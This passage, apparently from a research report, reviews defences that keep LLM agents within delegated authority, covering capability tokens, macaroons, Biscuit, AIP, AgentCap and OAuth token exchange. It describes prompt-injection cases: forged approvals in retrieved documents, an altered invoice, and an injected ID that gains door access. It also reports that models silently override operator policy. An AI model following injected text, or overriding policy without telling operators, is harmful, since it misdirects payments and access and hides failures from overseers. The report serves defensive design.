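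When a policy at the start of the system message conflicted with a later line, the Qwen models usually followed the later line. OpenAI's gpt-oss models, when they acted, followed the policy more often than the later line. But in tasks that involved tools or writing files, every model in the study followed the policy less often when it was in the system message than when the same text, labelled as operator policy, appeared in an ordinary user message. By a keyword count, fewer than 3% of replies to a conflict between two sources mentioned the conflict or hedged about it, so an operator who read the output would rarely learn that the model had overridden a policy.

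Laddha and colleagues mostly tested harmless conflicts, such as rival naming styles for the fields of a data file, and left out the leading closed models. A model may follow a ban on payments more reliably than a naming convention when instructions conflict. Still, their results are evidence against relying only on a message's official role to protect a spending limit.

### A check behind a compromised reviewer

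Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) assumed that an agent would fail and tested whether ordinary code could contain the damage (*Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*). In their four-component pipeline, built around a database of email records, a Supervisor hands out a task, a Researcher gathers information, a Validator approves or rejects the action, and an Executor carries it out. They ran 36 safe and 24 unsafe tasks, each with three random seeds.

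The Executor could apply two checks before acting. One required a signed token valid for a single use on that task. The other checked the proposed action and the resources it would affect against a separate policy. This policy check did not read the documents the Researcher had found, and the Validator's approval could not change its result.

In the main attack, the Validator was compromised and approved everything. Without the checks, all of the unsafe actions went through. With both checks on, none did, although the Validator still approved them all. Safin and colleagues therefore report the rate of bypassed reviews, which stayed at 100%, separately from the rate of unsafe actions. A company that looked only at the rate of unsafe actions could keep using a broken reviewer without noticing.

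In this test, the researchers replaced the Validator with a short routine that forged approvals. Its 100% failure rate was therefore guaranteed by the setup, and no attacker fooled a language model. This is a reasonable way to test checks that should hold whatever the reviewer does, but it doesn't measure how often a real reviewer would fail.

Safin and colleagues then switched the two checks on and off separately, against an attacker who held the signing key:

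| Checks in force | Unsafe actions carried out |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| Signed token only | 100% |
| Policy check only | 0% |
| Both | 0% |

The token failed because the attacker had the signing key and could sign a valid token for each unsafe action. An attacker could do the same without stealing the key by taking over an agent that can sign approvals, such as a company's reviewing agent. The policy check held because holding the key didn't change which actions were permitted.

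Signed tokens may still be worth having because they should stop an attacker without the key from forging or reusing them. Safin and colleagues did not test that weaker attacker, and they ran this comparison with only one seed.

The results also depend heavily on the quality of the policy. The first version of the policy copied the safe and unsafe labels that the researchers used for grading, so zero unsafe actions showed only that the code enforced its list. They repeated the attacks with a hand-written list of permitted actions that did not use the labels, and again no unsafe action got through. But the same researchers had written the tasks, and their list agreed with the labels on all 60 of them. A company with thousands of tools and many staff exceptions is unlikely to write such an accurate policy.

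A second attack did involve a live model, Gemma 4 31B. The Researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval, and the Validator judged the resulting summary. No unsafe action went through, even with the checks off. The attack instead made the Validator reject many safe tasks, 59% with the checks off and 49% with them on. The checks can't have caused that difference, since they act only after the Validator has approved something.

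Adding another model call to remove forged claims of approval before the review cut the share of safe tasks rejected to 7%. The Validator then approved about one unsafe task in 24, and the checks in code stopped those. This is the study's only evidence of code catching a live model's mistake, and it comes from one model in one pipeline, tested with a forgery that was easy to spot.

### A broker between agents and tools

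Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, propose that an agent should be unable to exceed the authority somebody explicitly gave it, even if an attacker controls everything its model produces. Both work for VotalAI, which sells LLM Shield, a product based on the same principles, so they have a commercial interest in finding a gap. They have not released the small program they evaluated, which is separate from the product.

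They first looked for that gap in three popular toolkits for building agents, LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen, and in MCP's authorization rules. They considered four threats: a confused deputy, a stolen token, an agent that gains extra permissions, and a compromised sub-agent with too much access. By their account, the toolkits' default settings prevent none of these. MCP binds each token to one server, which partly protects against stolen tokens, but it doesn't narrow permissions from one agent to the next.

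Some of this analysis is empirical only in a loose sense. Dantuluri and Sundi ran only LangGraph, with a scripted agent in place of a language model. They inspected the code of CrewAI and AutoGen and read MCP's specification. Reading the code is a fair way to find out what the default settings include. They also cite an independent audit by Mellafe Zuvic (2026), which found that LangGraph and two other toolkits do not by default reauthorize each call with its actual arguments. None of the toolkits Dantuluri and Sundi analyzed is presented as an authorization system, so developers who want these checks have to add them.

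Dantuluri and Sundi propose a broker, a program of about 160 lines that sits between agents and tools. When one agent passes work to another, the broker issues a new token that covers only the sub-task, expires quickly and works only for the receiving agent. Every tool call must go through the broker, which checks the token without using a model. The broker accepted none of 200,000 random or altered tokens and withstood eleven attacks on its design. But an attacker could use a stolen token by also presenting the victim's proof of identity, so the protection is no stronger than that proof.

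They then measured how much a compromised sub-agent could do in 2,000 random scenarios. It could reach all 8,100 actions in the environment with a broad bearer token, but only 1.5 on average with the broker.

Both numbers come from the set-up. The artificial environment contained 8,100 actions, and the researchers gave their unprotected system a token that covered all of them. The 1.5 is the average size of the sub-tasks they generated. With an environment of 81,000 actions, the contrast would have been ten times as large. Dantuluri and Sundi acknowledge this and put more weight on the sound principle that, with a narrow token, the possible damage depends on the size of the task, not on how many tools the company owns. They did not test the broker with a live model, so they have no figures for how often an agent would need a permission its token lacked.

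All of these experiments support enforcement outside the model. A model's obedience varies with the wording of a message, its place in the conversation and the number of sources involved, and an attacker can influence some of these. A check in code that compares 480 with 500 gives the same result whatever is written in the invoice. Such checks are also fast. Dantuluri and Sundi measured about 2.6 millionths of a second per decision on a laptop, while a model takes a good part of a second or longer to answer.

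That figure leaves out most of the work, because somebody has to run the broker, write the permissions and keep them up to date. Every route to the action must also pass through the check. A limit at the payment tool is of little use if the finance agent also has the password to the bank's website. The agents in the Discord study had unrestricted access to a command shell and could edit their own operating instructions, so they would have had many ways around a check on a few tools.

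Dantuluri and Sundi cite a 2026 survey of 7,973 live MCP servers by Zhou and colleagues, who found that more than 40% offered their tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 OAuth-protected servers, and all of them had at least one authentication flaw.

### What a permission still allows

Dantuluri and Sundi list the confused deputy among the threats that their broker "blocked". Their definition of the threat includes the words "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The broker can't block a threat defined this way in general, because it allows any action that the agent has authority for. They acknowledge in their description of the design that a fully hijacked agent can still exercise its grant.

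What the broker can stop is the part of the problem that comes from excess permission. Suppose that the finance agent receives a grant for one payment to Harbour Print, of at most 500 euros, by Friday, and that an attacker then takes control of the agent's model. A correct check would give these results:

| What the agent tries | Result |
|---|---|
| Pay 5,000 euros | Refused |
| Pay a different supplier | Refused |
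| Pay 500 euros on an invoice for 480 | Allowed |
| Pay 480 euros to the attacker's account under Harbour Print's name | Allowed, unless the grant also fixes the account number |

Hardy's customer had no right to the billing file, so a capability system would have prevented the overwriting. It would not stop the payment to the altered account number, because Ana has the right to pay 480 euros from her account. A grant limited to the correct account number could stop that payment, but Ana or her assistant would need to know the number when making the grant.

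Ji and colleagues produced a failure of this kind with CaMeL, a defence that plans the order of an agent's tool calls from the user's request alone, before the agent reads any outside text. A homeowner asked an agent to give his daughter access to the front door and said her ID was in a recent message. The agent planned two calls, one to read the message and one to grant access. An attacker had added text containing a different ID to the message. The agent made only the two calls it had planned and gave the attacker access to the house.

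A model's judgement is unreliable, but it could be useful here. A second model might flag a message for containing two IDs, while the same message would pass a rule that checks only whether the owner ordered a door grant. A suspicious model may also reject half of the honest requests, as the Validator did, whereas a permission check accepts every dishonest request that fits the grant.

A stricter rule that refused every grant of door access based on a visitor's message would keep out the attacker, but also the daughter. Instead of refusing, SEAgent can ask the user and show the path that the information took. But this would only tell the homeowner that the ID came from a message, which he already knew. He would still have to notice that the ID wasn't his daughter's.

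## How does a capability token pass on limited authority?

Hardy's remedy for the compiler was to use a capability in place of a file name, an idea that was already more than twenty years old. Time-sharing computers of the 1960s ran programs for many people at once, and their designers had to keep one person's program away from another's data. One proposal gave each computation a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to one object, such as a segment of memory, and recorded whether the computation could read it, write to it or run it. A program referred to a segment by the position of its entry on the list, so it could not refer to a segment it had no permission to use.

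### Names and capabilities

Most systems work the other way round and keep a list of permitted users with each resource. Miller, Yee and Shapiro (2003), in *Capability Myths Demolished*, compare the two arrangements using a table of permissions. For the payment company, part of that table might look like this:

| | Ana's account | Ben's account |
|---|---|---|
| Ana | pay | |
| Ben | | pay |
| Finance agent | pay | pay |

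Permissions can be laid out in a table with a row for each person or agent and a column for each resource. An access control list stores one column, such as everyone who may pay from Ana's account, while a capability list stores one row, such as everything the finance agent may use. Miller and colleagues call it a myth that the two are equivalent, a view many engineers held because both lists come from the same table.

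Suppose Ben sends the finance agent a bill and asks it to charge Ana's account. Under an access control list, the finance agent passes on the account number, the payment company finds the agent on the list for that account, and Ana pays Ben's bill. The payment goes through because the company checks the finance agent's permission, even though Ben chose the account. If the system uses capabilities, Ben has to hand over a capability for the account he wants to charge, and he has one only for his own. A capability both identifies an account and grants permission to charge it, so Ben can't combine his choice of account with somebody else's permission.

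Miller and colleagues use the term ambient authority for power that a program exercises without selecting it. They compare it to a door that opens by itself when an approved person walks up. With capabilities, the person has to choose a key, but they warn that someone who tries every key on the ring can still become a confused deputy. The finance agent may hold tokens for hundreds of customers, so its software has to keep Ana's token attached to Ana's task and not search the whole collection for one that works.

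Capabilities also work better for short-lived callers. The finance agent might start a helper program for one invoice and shut it down a minute later. With an access control list, the payment company would have to add the helper's name and then remove it. With capabilities, the finance agent can give the helper a narrower version of its own capability. This narrowing is called attenuation.

A token sent across the internet is weaker than an entry on a 1960s capability list, though. In the systems that Miller and colleagues favour, the operating system or programming language controls the capabilities, and a program can pass one only to another program that it can already reach. A signed certificate is ordinary data, so its holder can copy it to anyone, and anyone who sees it can copy the account name without the permission. On the risk of confused deputies, Miller and colleagues mark access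 control lists as a danger, signed certificates as "better" and system-controlled capabilities as "best". No single operating system runs the assistant, the finance agent and the payment tool, so MCP and A2A can only use signed certificates.

### A macaroon for Ana's invoice

*Macaroons* (Birgisson, Politz and colleagues, 2014) introduces a token, the macaroon, whose authority any holder can narrow without contacting the company that issued it. A macaroon consists of an identifier, a list of restrictions called caveats, and one keyed hash.

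Suppose that Ana has logged in at the payment company and allowed her assistant to pay from her account. The company picks a random secret key, K, files it under the identifier `id-83`, and computes a keyed hash of the identifier. After that, everyone who adds a caveat computes one more hash, using the previous hash as the key:

```text
Payment company:   h0 = HMAC(K,  "id-83")

Ana's assistant:   h1 = HMAC(h0, "payee == Harbour Print")
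                   h2 = HMAC(h1, "amount_eur <= 500")
                   h3 = HMAC(h2, "time < Saturday 00:00")

Finance agent:     h4 = HMAC(h3, "amount_eur <= 480")
```

HMAC is a standard keyed hash. The token changes like this over the two hops:

1. The payment company gives the assistant `id-83` and h0. With these, the assistant can make any payment from Ana's account.
2. The assistant adds Ana's three limits. It sends the finance agent the identifier, the three caveats and h3, but none of the earlier hashes.
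3. The finance agent reads the invoice, adds a ceiling of 480 euros, and calls the payment tool with the identifier, all four caveats and h4. It didn't have to add anything, but the tighter ceiling limits the damage if someone steals the token on the way.

To verify the token, the payment company uses `id-83` to look up K. It recomputes all five hashes from the caveats in the token and compares its h4 with the one it received. If they match, nobody has altered, removed or reordered a caveat. The company then tests every caveat against the request: the payee is Harbour Print, 480 is within both ceilings, and it is still Friday by the company's own clock. If any caveat fails, the company refuses the payment.

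Suppose the finance agent wants to drop the 500-euro ceiling. It would need a hash that covers only the payee and the deadline, which is `HMAC(h1, "time < Saturday 00:00")`. But it never received h1, and computing h1 from h3 would mean recovering an HMAC key from its output, which nobody knows a practical way to do. Changing 500 to 5,000 fails for the same reason. The agent can add `amount_eur <= 5000` and the token will still verify, but the payment must still satisfy the original 500-euro caveat.

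A little set notation shows why this always works. Write A(T) for the set of requests that a token T permits. If a holder adds a caveat c, the new token permits

```text
A(T + c) = A(T) ∩ {requests that satisfy c}
```

and the part that two sets have in common can't be larger than either of them. Nobody has to inspect a new caveat to make sure that it narrows the permission, because a caveat can't do anything else.

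The assistant still holds h0, though, and narrowing a copy doesn't restrict the original. An attacker who takes over the assistant can therefore pay anybody from Ana's account. The payment company can reduce this risk by adding its own caveats before it issues the macaroon, as the storage service does in Birgisson and colleagues' main example.

A caveat can also require proof from a third party. For example, the assistant might require Ana to confirm the payment through a service on her phone. It picks a new key, R, and puts two encrypted copies of R into the caveat. One copy, together with the question to ask Ana, is for the confirmation service. The other is for the payment company, which can decrypt it with a hash it recomputes during verification. When Ana agrees, the confirmation service issues a second macaroon whose chain of hashes starts from R. Before presenting both macaroons, the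 finance agent's software ties the second to the first so that a dishonest recipient can't use Ana's confirmation for something else. The payment company can check the second macaroon even if it has never dealt with the confirmation service.

By default, a macaroon is a bearer token, so a thief can use it within its limits until it expires on Saturday. Adding a caveat that requires the sender to sign with a particular private key makes the token sender-constrained.

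### Who can verify a token

Only the payment company can verify Ana's macaroon, because verification requires K, so the finance agent has to start work without knowing whether the token is genuine. If the company shared K with the finance agent, the agent could make itself a new macaroon with no caveats. A macaroon is also weak evidence in a dispute between Ana and the payment company, since the company could have computed every hash itself.

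Public-key signatures remove this restriction. Biscuit, a token format now hosted by the Eclipse Foundation, replaces the chain of hashes with a chain of signed blocks. Ana's token would look roughly like this:

```text
Block 0   right to pay from Ana's account;  public key P1
          signed with the payment company's private key
Block 1   Harbour Print, 500 euros, Friday; public key P2
          signed with private key S1
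Block 2   480 euros;                        public key P3
          signed with private key S2
Attached  private key S3
```

The payment company generates a fresh pair of keys, P1 and S1. It puts P1 in the block it signs and attaches S1 to the token. The assistant uses S1 to sign its own block, which contains the next public key, P2. It replaces S1 with S2 and destroys S1. The finance agent does the same with S2 and S3.

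A verifier checks each signature with the public key in the previous block, and checks that the attached private key matches the last public key. If the finance agent cut off block 1 to remove Ana's limits, the token would end with P1, and the finance agent would have to attach S1, which it doesn't have. A holder can also seal the token by replacing the attached key with a final signature, so that nobody can add another block.

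Anyone with the payment company's public key can verify this token but cannot forge one. The finance agent can therefore check the token before accepting the job, and an auditor can check it a year later without the company's help.

The caveats are written in Datalog, a small logic language. For Ana's ceiling, the assistant would write `check if amount_eur($a), $a <= 500`. The payment tool supplies the fact `amount_eur(480)` from the request, and the check succeeds. Datalog is more powerful than a list of caveats but needs more care, because a block can contain facts as well as checks. In the specification's example, a token lets its holder read one file, and the holder appends a block that grants the right to read a second file. The attempt fails because the verifier by default takes rights only from the first block and from its own records. A developer can tell the verifier to trust other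 blocks too, but has to do so carefully.

Birgisson and colleagues knew about public-key designs but chose keyed hashes for macaroons, largely for speed. On their server, computing a keyed hash (HMAC) took 2.8 microseconds, an RSA signature took 458, and generating a new RSA key pair took 54,000. Those times made a design that needs a new key pair at every hop unattractive. Biscuit uses a newer signature scheme, Ed25519, and can verify a whole chain of blocks in less than a millisecond. For agents that spend seconds waiting for a language model, the speed of macaroons is now only a weak reason to choose them.

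Both formats carry scope limits well but leave out most of the delegation chain, including who imposed each limit. The assistant signs its Biscuit block with a throwaway key that came with the token, and a macaroon contains no names unless somebody writes one into a caveat. The payment company can see that somebody restricted the payment to Harbour Print, but not that Ana's assistant did so or that the assistant gave the job to the finance agent.

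### AIP adds names to the chain

Prakash (2026), in *AIP*, proposes the Agent Identity Protocol, which builds on Biscuit and adds identities, a record of the result, and rules for sending the token over MCP and A2A. Its Invocation-Bound Capability Token comes in two versions. The compact version is an ordinary signed token for a single hop. The chained version is a Biscuit token with three kinds of block, which might look like this for Ana's payment:

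| Block | Who adds it | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Ana's own software | Ana's identity, permitted tools, budget, expiry time, maximum number of delegations |
| Delegation | Ana's assistant | "From assistant to finance agent", payment tool only, lower budget, reason: "pay invoice 2071" |
| Completion (optional) | Finance agent | Status, a hash of the result, cost |

If the finance agent handed the job to a helper, it would add a second delegation block. Each delegation can keep or reduce the tools, the budget and the lifetime, but can't extend them. Each block must include a reason, so that an auditor can later see why the handover took place.

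An AIP token's chain begins with the person or system that gives the order, whereas a macaroon's begins with the payment company, which controls the account and can grant access to it. With the AIP token, the payment company can confirm that the holder of a certain key ordered the payment, but it must already know from an earlier login or a contract that the key is Ana's and that Ana may spend from the account.

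The agents' names also need to be backed by signatures. Prakash describes each agent signing its delegation block with its own key, whereas Biscuit signs an appended block with the throwaway key attached to the token. If that were the only signature, someone who stole the token could add a false record that Ana's assistant had delegated the job to them. To prevent this, Biscuit has an optional second signature, which an agent makes with its permanent key and which is valid only for that token. A payment company that relies on the names would have to require that signature or an equivalent one.

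The token travels in a separate header over MCP and in the task's metadata over A2A. A2A agents may ignore metadata they don't recognize, but this matters less for a token than for a separate spending limit, because the token includes the limit in the permission itself. A finance agent that ignores Ana's token can't use a payment tool that requires one, though it may have another way to pay.

A chained token without delegations is 444 bytes in Prakash's Python implementation and 520 bytes in the Rust one. Each delegation adds 340 to 380 bytes. A token with five delegations is under 2.5 kilobytes, below the 8 kilobytes that Prakash takes as the limit for web headers.

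Prakash also reports that AIP adds 0.22 milliseconds to an MCP call in its compact version, which can't record a delegation, and 0.18 milliseconds in its chained version. Both tests ran the client and server on the same computer, so the times leave out any internet delay, and a server that meets an unfamiliar issuer has to fetch its public key first. In ten runs with two live calls to Gemini 2.5 Flash, all the work on AIP tokens took 2.35 milliseconds out of about 2.7 seconds. Even if a real network made that work ten times slower, a user would hardly notice.

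**Attacks.** Prakash tried six attacks, 100 times each, on AIP and on an ordinary signed token:

| Attack | AIP | Ordinary signed token |
|---|---|---|
| Call a tool outside the grant | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegate more often than the grant permits | Rejected | Accepted |
| Use an expired token | Rejected | Rejected |
| Use a token signed with the wrong key | Rejected | Rejected |
| Delegate without giving a reason | Rejected | Accepted |
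| Change a character in the token | Rejected | Rejected |

AIP rejected all 600 attempts. This is a useful test of the software, but it is smaller than it looks, because a script produced each bad token and a verifier that rejects one expired token will reject the next 99 as well. The ordinary token failed in two rows because it has no field for the number of delegations or the reason, so those rows compare features. An agent could also satisfy the rule requiring a reason by entering "routine" every time.

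No attack in the set tried to mislead a language model. A finance agent deceived by the altered invoice would still present a valid token. Prakash says the token cannot prevent misuse within the granted scope, or stop a thief from replaying a stolen token before it expires.

Prakash prefers tokens that last less than an hour, to limit how long a thief could use a stolen one. Ana allows her errand until Friday, so her software would have to keep issuing new tokens or accept that a stolen one could be used for longer.

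AIP is one person's proposal so far. Prakash submitted *Agent Identity Protocol (AIP)* (2026) as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes the OAuth standards, and the draft reached its second version in August. Anyone can submit an individual draft, and it has no official standing. Researchers at Google DeepMind have proposed a similar token based on macaroons, without an implementation.

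### AgentCap's rule for a child token

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, state the requirement for a valid delegation as a formula. When an agent derives a child token from a parent token, the two must satisfy five conditions, where the prime marks the child's value:

```text
action'    =  action
resource'  =  resource
budget'    ≤  budget
expiry'    ≤  expiry
depth'     <  depth
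```

Depth is the number of further delegations the token allows. Suppose a supervising agent holds a token for writing to `bank_account/transfers`, with a budget of three, a lifetime of 30 seconds and a depth of two. It can give a worker a token for the same action and resource with a budget of one, a lifetime of 20 seconds and a depth of one, but not one with a budget of four or a depth of two.

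The relation is transitive, so if every token in a chain is valid relative to the one before it, the last is also valid relative to the first. Because the depth is a whole number that falls at every step, a token with a depth of two can have at most two generations of descendants. To verify a chain, the software works back from the last token to the first. At every step it checks the signature, the five conditions and whether anyone has revoked the token, without relying on the result of any earlier check.

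AgentCap guarantees attenuation differently from macaroons. A macaroon's holder can add any restriction, and the verifier tests every restriction against the final request. AgentCap's verifier compares the parent and child field by field, so it can reject a bad delegation without looking at any request. However, an agent can narrow only what has a field. Action and resource must stay the same, so the supervisor can't limit a transfer permission to Harbour Print by changing the resource. AIP is more flexible because an agent can remove tools from the list.

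In AgentCap, the budget is the number of calls the token allows, not an amount of money, so none of the five conditions can express Ana's 500-euro limit. A token with a budget of one could allow a payment of 5,000 euros to Harbour Print.

AgentCap has other checks for the contents of a call. Its policy engine, a program outside the model, issues a token for a proposed call only if the agent has declared an approved purpose and already holds certain other permissions. A policy can also mark an argument, such as the recipient of a payment, as sensitive. The engine then refuses the call if the recipient's details appear only in untrusted content, such as a retrieved document. This rule would probably stop the payment to the altered account number, but it would also stop a legitimate payment if the emailed invoice were the only source of the number.

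Unlike the attacks on AIP, the main tests of AgentCap used live models. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao ran 949 attacks from AgentDojo, the benchmark that Ji and colleagues used for SEAgent, and 1,054 from InjecAgent, a similar one:

| Benchmark and model | Attacks that succeeded without AgentCap | With AgentCap |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, GPT-4o | 45.6% | 5.1% |
| AgentDojo, GPT-5.4 | 33.2% | 0% |
| InjecAgent, GPT-4o | 23.2% | 8.6% |
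| InjecAgent, GPT-5.4 | 12.0% | 0% |

Without an attack, AgentCap lowered the agents' task completion rate by 2 to 7.2 percentage points. The researchers wrote each policy from the tool and task descriptions and froze it before the tests, which makes the results more convincing than if they had adjusted it afterwards. They ran each combination only once.

These figures are good evidence for checking calls outside the model, but they provide little evidence about delegation, because the benchmarks attack an agent through its tools and most of the protection came from checks on purposes and arguments. On delegation, Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao report that AgentCap rejected nine scripted attempts to widen a permission or to use it in an unrelated session. A chain of three delegations took about 0.15 milliseconds to process.

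AgentCap tokens also work only within one session, under one policy engine. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao leave delegation between separately managed agents for future work. Ana's request passes through three companies. AIP addresses this case, which nobody has yet tested with live attacks on this scale.

### Grants that are too broad

Some attacks got past AgentCap because the policy did not mark an argument as sensitive or a source as untrusted. The tokens were valid, and the engine enforced the policy correctly. A chain of signatures preserves the limits set in it, even when they are too generous. For instance, Prakash's example chain starts with a token that covers every tool.

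In Ana's case, something has to turn "pay this invoice, at most 500 euros, by Friday" into caveats. If the assistant's language model does that and leaves out the payee, the finance agent will be able to pay anyone, even though every later hash and signature is correct. The model might also have read the fraudulent invoice before it wrote the caveats. It would be safer for ordinary code to take the limits from a form Ana has confirmed.

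Attenuation also applies to each token separately. If the assistant gives each of two finance agents a 500-euro token, both tokens are valid and narrower than the original, but together they permit 1,000 euros of spending. Prakash states that AIP treats the budget as a ceiling for each token and keeps no running total. The verifier checks only that the budget isn't negative, so other software has to limit what the agent spends.

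### Agreeing on what a limit means

A caveat such as `payee == Harbour Print` works only if the payment company knows what `payee` refers to. Birgisson and colleagues left the meaning of caveats to each service, but added that macaroon systems need a common library of well-known caveats for things like expiry times and network addresses. No such standard has emerged. Madden (2024), in slides on macaroons, lists this as a reason not to use them, but also shows how some standard OAuth fields, such as the scope and expiry time, can serve as caveats.

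Birgisson and colleagues' examples of macaroon caveats include expiry times and restrictions on the arguments of a request, so Prakash is wrong to argue that caveats are too simple to express time limits or budgets. Biscuit adds a common notation, Datalog. Two companies that both use it can parse each other's checks, but they still have to agree on whether to call the payee field `payee` or `recipient`.

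If they don't agree, a capability token at least fails safely. A macaroon's verifier must establish that every caveat is true, so it rejects a token with a caveat it doesn't recognise. A Biscuit check for `payee` also fails if the payment tool has supplied only a `recipient`. Ana's invoice goes unpaid, but her money stays in her account.

There is a greater danger when companies use the same word in different ways. AIP expresses budgets in US dollars in its compact tokens and in whole cents in its chained ones. A developer who confused the two could set a limit a hundred times too high, and the signature would still be valid. Ana's ceiling is in euros, so it would need either a conversion or a new field.

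AIP's simplest set of rules, which Prakash recommends for all deployments, covers permitted tools, the budget, the number of delegations and the expiry time. It has no rule for who receives a payment. To restrict the money to Harbour Print, the assistant's developers would have to write their own rule and persuade the payment company to support it.

### Who reports the result

When the finance agent finishes, it can add a completion block with a status, a cost and a hash of the result. The signature shows that the finance agent made this report and that nobody has changed it since. The hash lets Ana's assistant confirm that a receipt matches the one the finance agent reported. Neither shows that Harbour Print received any money. Prakash describes completion blocks as self-reported by default, and lists fabricated results among the problems that AIP doesn't address.

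AIP allows two stronger forms, in which either the party that delegated the work or an outside party checks the result and adds its own signature. That signature is only as reliable as the check, so an assistant that signs whatever the finance agent reports adds nothing. The payment company would be a better signer because it moved the money and can sign a statement that 480 euros left Ana's account. But that statement would also be true in the case of the altered invoice.

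## How does OAuth record that one party acts for another?

Under OAuth, an agent that needs a token for the next hop usually requests it from an authorization server, which decides what the new token permits and whom it names. *RFC 8693* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, 2020), the standard that defines delegation and impersonation, calls this procedure token exchange. By contrast, the holder of a macaroon or a Biscuit can narrow its permissions without asking anyone.

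### Exchanging a token for Ana's payment

Assume for now that the assistant, the finance agent and the payment company all rely on one authorization server, `auth.example`. Ana has logged in there and allowed her assistant to arrange payments. The assistant sends the finance agent the job, together with a token that names Ana and shows that the assistant is acting for her. This token is valid only at the finance agent, so the agent exchanges it for one that the payment tool will accept:

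1. The finance agent logs in to the authorization server and hands over two tokens. The subject token identifies the person the request is for, and the actor token identifies the party that will use the new token.
2. The server validates both tokens and decides under its own policy whether the finance agent may act for Ana at the payment tool.
3. The server issues a new token, often a short-lived one. The token in the RFC's main example lasts one minute.
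4. The finance agent calls the payment tool with the new token. The old token normally stays valid, because an exchange doesn't use it up.

Slightly simplified, the request in step 1 has these fields:

```text
grant_type      token-exchange
subject_token   the token that came with the assistant's message
actor_token     a token that identifies the finance agent
resource        https://pay.example
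scope           payments:write
```

The contents of the new token might be:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://auth.example",
  "aud": "https://pay.example",
  "exp": 1796990400,
  "scope": "payments:write",
  "sub": "ana",
  "act": {
    "sub": "https://finance-agent.example",
    "act": {
      "sub": "https://assistant.example"
    }
  }
}
```

The top-level `sub` field names the subject, Ana. The outer `act` field names the current actor, the finance agent, and the `act` field inside it names the earlier actor, the assistant. In a longer chain, the earliest actor would be the most deeply nested. In the plain MCP call, neither Ana nor her assistant was still identified at this hop.

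Harbour Print and the 500-euro ceiling are still missing, and including them would take a further extension of OAuth. A careless request can also cover more than the agent needs. If the finance agent names two services and two scopes in one request, it requests both scopes at both services. A request meant to cover reading at a bookkeeping service and paying at the payment company would therefore also cover paying at the bookkeeping service. Jones and colleagues advise clients to limit the number of services they name.

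The actor token is optional. If the finance agent leaves it out, the result is impersonation, at least in the RFC's examples. The new token has Ana in `sub` and no `act` field, so the payment tool has no sign that an agent is involved. Even when the agent sends an actor token, the server can decide whether the new token names both parties.

### Who may become the actor

Before issuing the token, the server has to decide whether the finance agent is entitled to act for Ana. The subject token can help by naming an eligible party in advance:

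```json
"may_act": { "sub": "https://finance-agent.example" }
```

The server can compare this `may_act` claim with the actor token and refuse a stranger who has obtained the subject token. The claim is optional and identifies only the party that may act. Jones and colleagues state that expiry times and audiences have no meaning inside it, so it can't specify that the finance agent may act for Ana only until Friday and only at this payment company.

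It also doesn't identify an errand. The RFC requires the server to validate each token by the rules for its type, but not to check that the two tokens belong to the same errand. If the finance agent still has a valid token from Ana's last errand, it could pair that token with its own actor token and request access for a payment she never ordered. The `may_act` claim would not prevent this, because it names the finance agent. The server would need some other record of which errand each token belongs to.

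Servers can also choose whether to make the requesting party log in. Jones and colleagues warn that if a server skips this step, anyone who steals one token can trade it for others.

### Earlier actors are only a history

Under the RFC, a receiver deciding on access must consider only the token's top-level fields and the current actor. Earlier actors, recorded in nested `act` fields, are "informational only". A payment company can therefore refuse a call because the finance agent is making it, but not because it distrusts the assistant recorded one level further down.

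A vendor that claims to build on the standard therefore violates it if its product blocks calls based on the nested chain. The restriction matters because some useful defences depend on the whole path. SEAgent stopped a search agent from opening a front door through a smart-lock agent by applying a rule to the first agent in the path. A payment company could not base the same rule on nested `act` fields and still comply with the RFC.

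The nested chain would be weak evidence for a rule such as "no more than two handovers" anyway. The authorization server's signature prevents the finance agent from editing the chain, but neither agent has signed its own entry, so the payment company has to trust that the server recorded the chain correctly. The RFC also doesn't specify whether an agent that exchanges a token twice should appear twice, so two companies enforcing the same limit could count the same chain differently.

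The authorization server is better placed to check the path because it processes every handover as it happens. When the finance agent asks for its token, the subject token still lists the assistant as the current actor, and the actor token names the finance agent. The server can look up that pair in its policy and refuse the exchange if, say, this assistant may not use outside finance agents. The payment tool then relies on the server's check. An auditor can still use the nested chain to trace how an order reached the payment tool.

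### Does an exchange erase the chain?

The token exchange RFC defines nested actors to record a chain of delegation. One of its examples is a token that names a user, the service now acting for her and the service that acted before it. Prakash therefore misdescribes the standard when justifying AIP partly on the grounds that delegation through token exchange "produces a new token with no record of the original authorization chain". Prakash's own survey also includes an OAuth profile, AAP, that represents delegation chains in signed tokens.

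OAuth does not guarantee a record that one party is acting for another. The server may issue an impersonation token, or name the current actor and omit the earlier ones. A company that buys software supporting token exchange can't tell from that alone whether its logs will contain the full chain of actors.

Several people are trying to close this gap. Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, note that the RFC has no common rules for preserving, extending, disclosing and validating a path across several exchanges. They define six profiles, which differ partly in whether a receiver sees the full path, a subset of it or only the actor. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, finds that existing standards also represent the actor inconsistently across token types and have no common way to mark what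 kind of entity the actor is.

Prakash makes two other, stronger criticisms of OAuth. Under token exchange, only the authorization server can narrow a permission, so the finance agent can't itself create a token with fewer permissions for a helper. And an authorization server can't verify tokens from another organisation unless it already has a relationship with that organisation.

### The case for naming both parties

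South's October 2025 white paper recommends tokens like the one above, which identify the user and the agent separately. With both identities in the token, the enforcement point can record who authorized the payment and which agent carried it out. It can also apply stricter rules to the agent than to Ana, such as letting the agent pay only known suppliers.

South also describes how a company could introduce such tokens gradually. A gateway in front of an older service could check the new token and replace it with the plain API key that the service expects. The company would get a good log at the gateway without rewriting the older service, but the service itself would still see only the key.

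Some agents bypass this arrangement. An agent that clicks through websites in Ana's browser uses her logged-in session, so no exchange takes place and the payment company sees only Ana. There is also a gap for agents that work for a whole team, for example in a shared chat channel, where the members have different permissions. OAuth was designed around individual users, and South reports that no popular protocol supports a shared agent.

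The traceability that helps an auditor can also harm privacy, because companies can use it to follow Ana from one service to another and build a profile of her. The RFC tells deployers to include only the data they need, and mentions pseudonyms as an option.

### A delegation signed by the user

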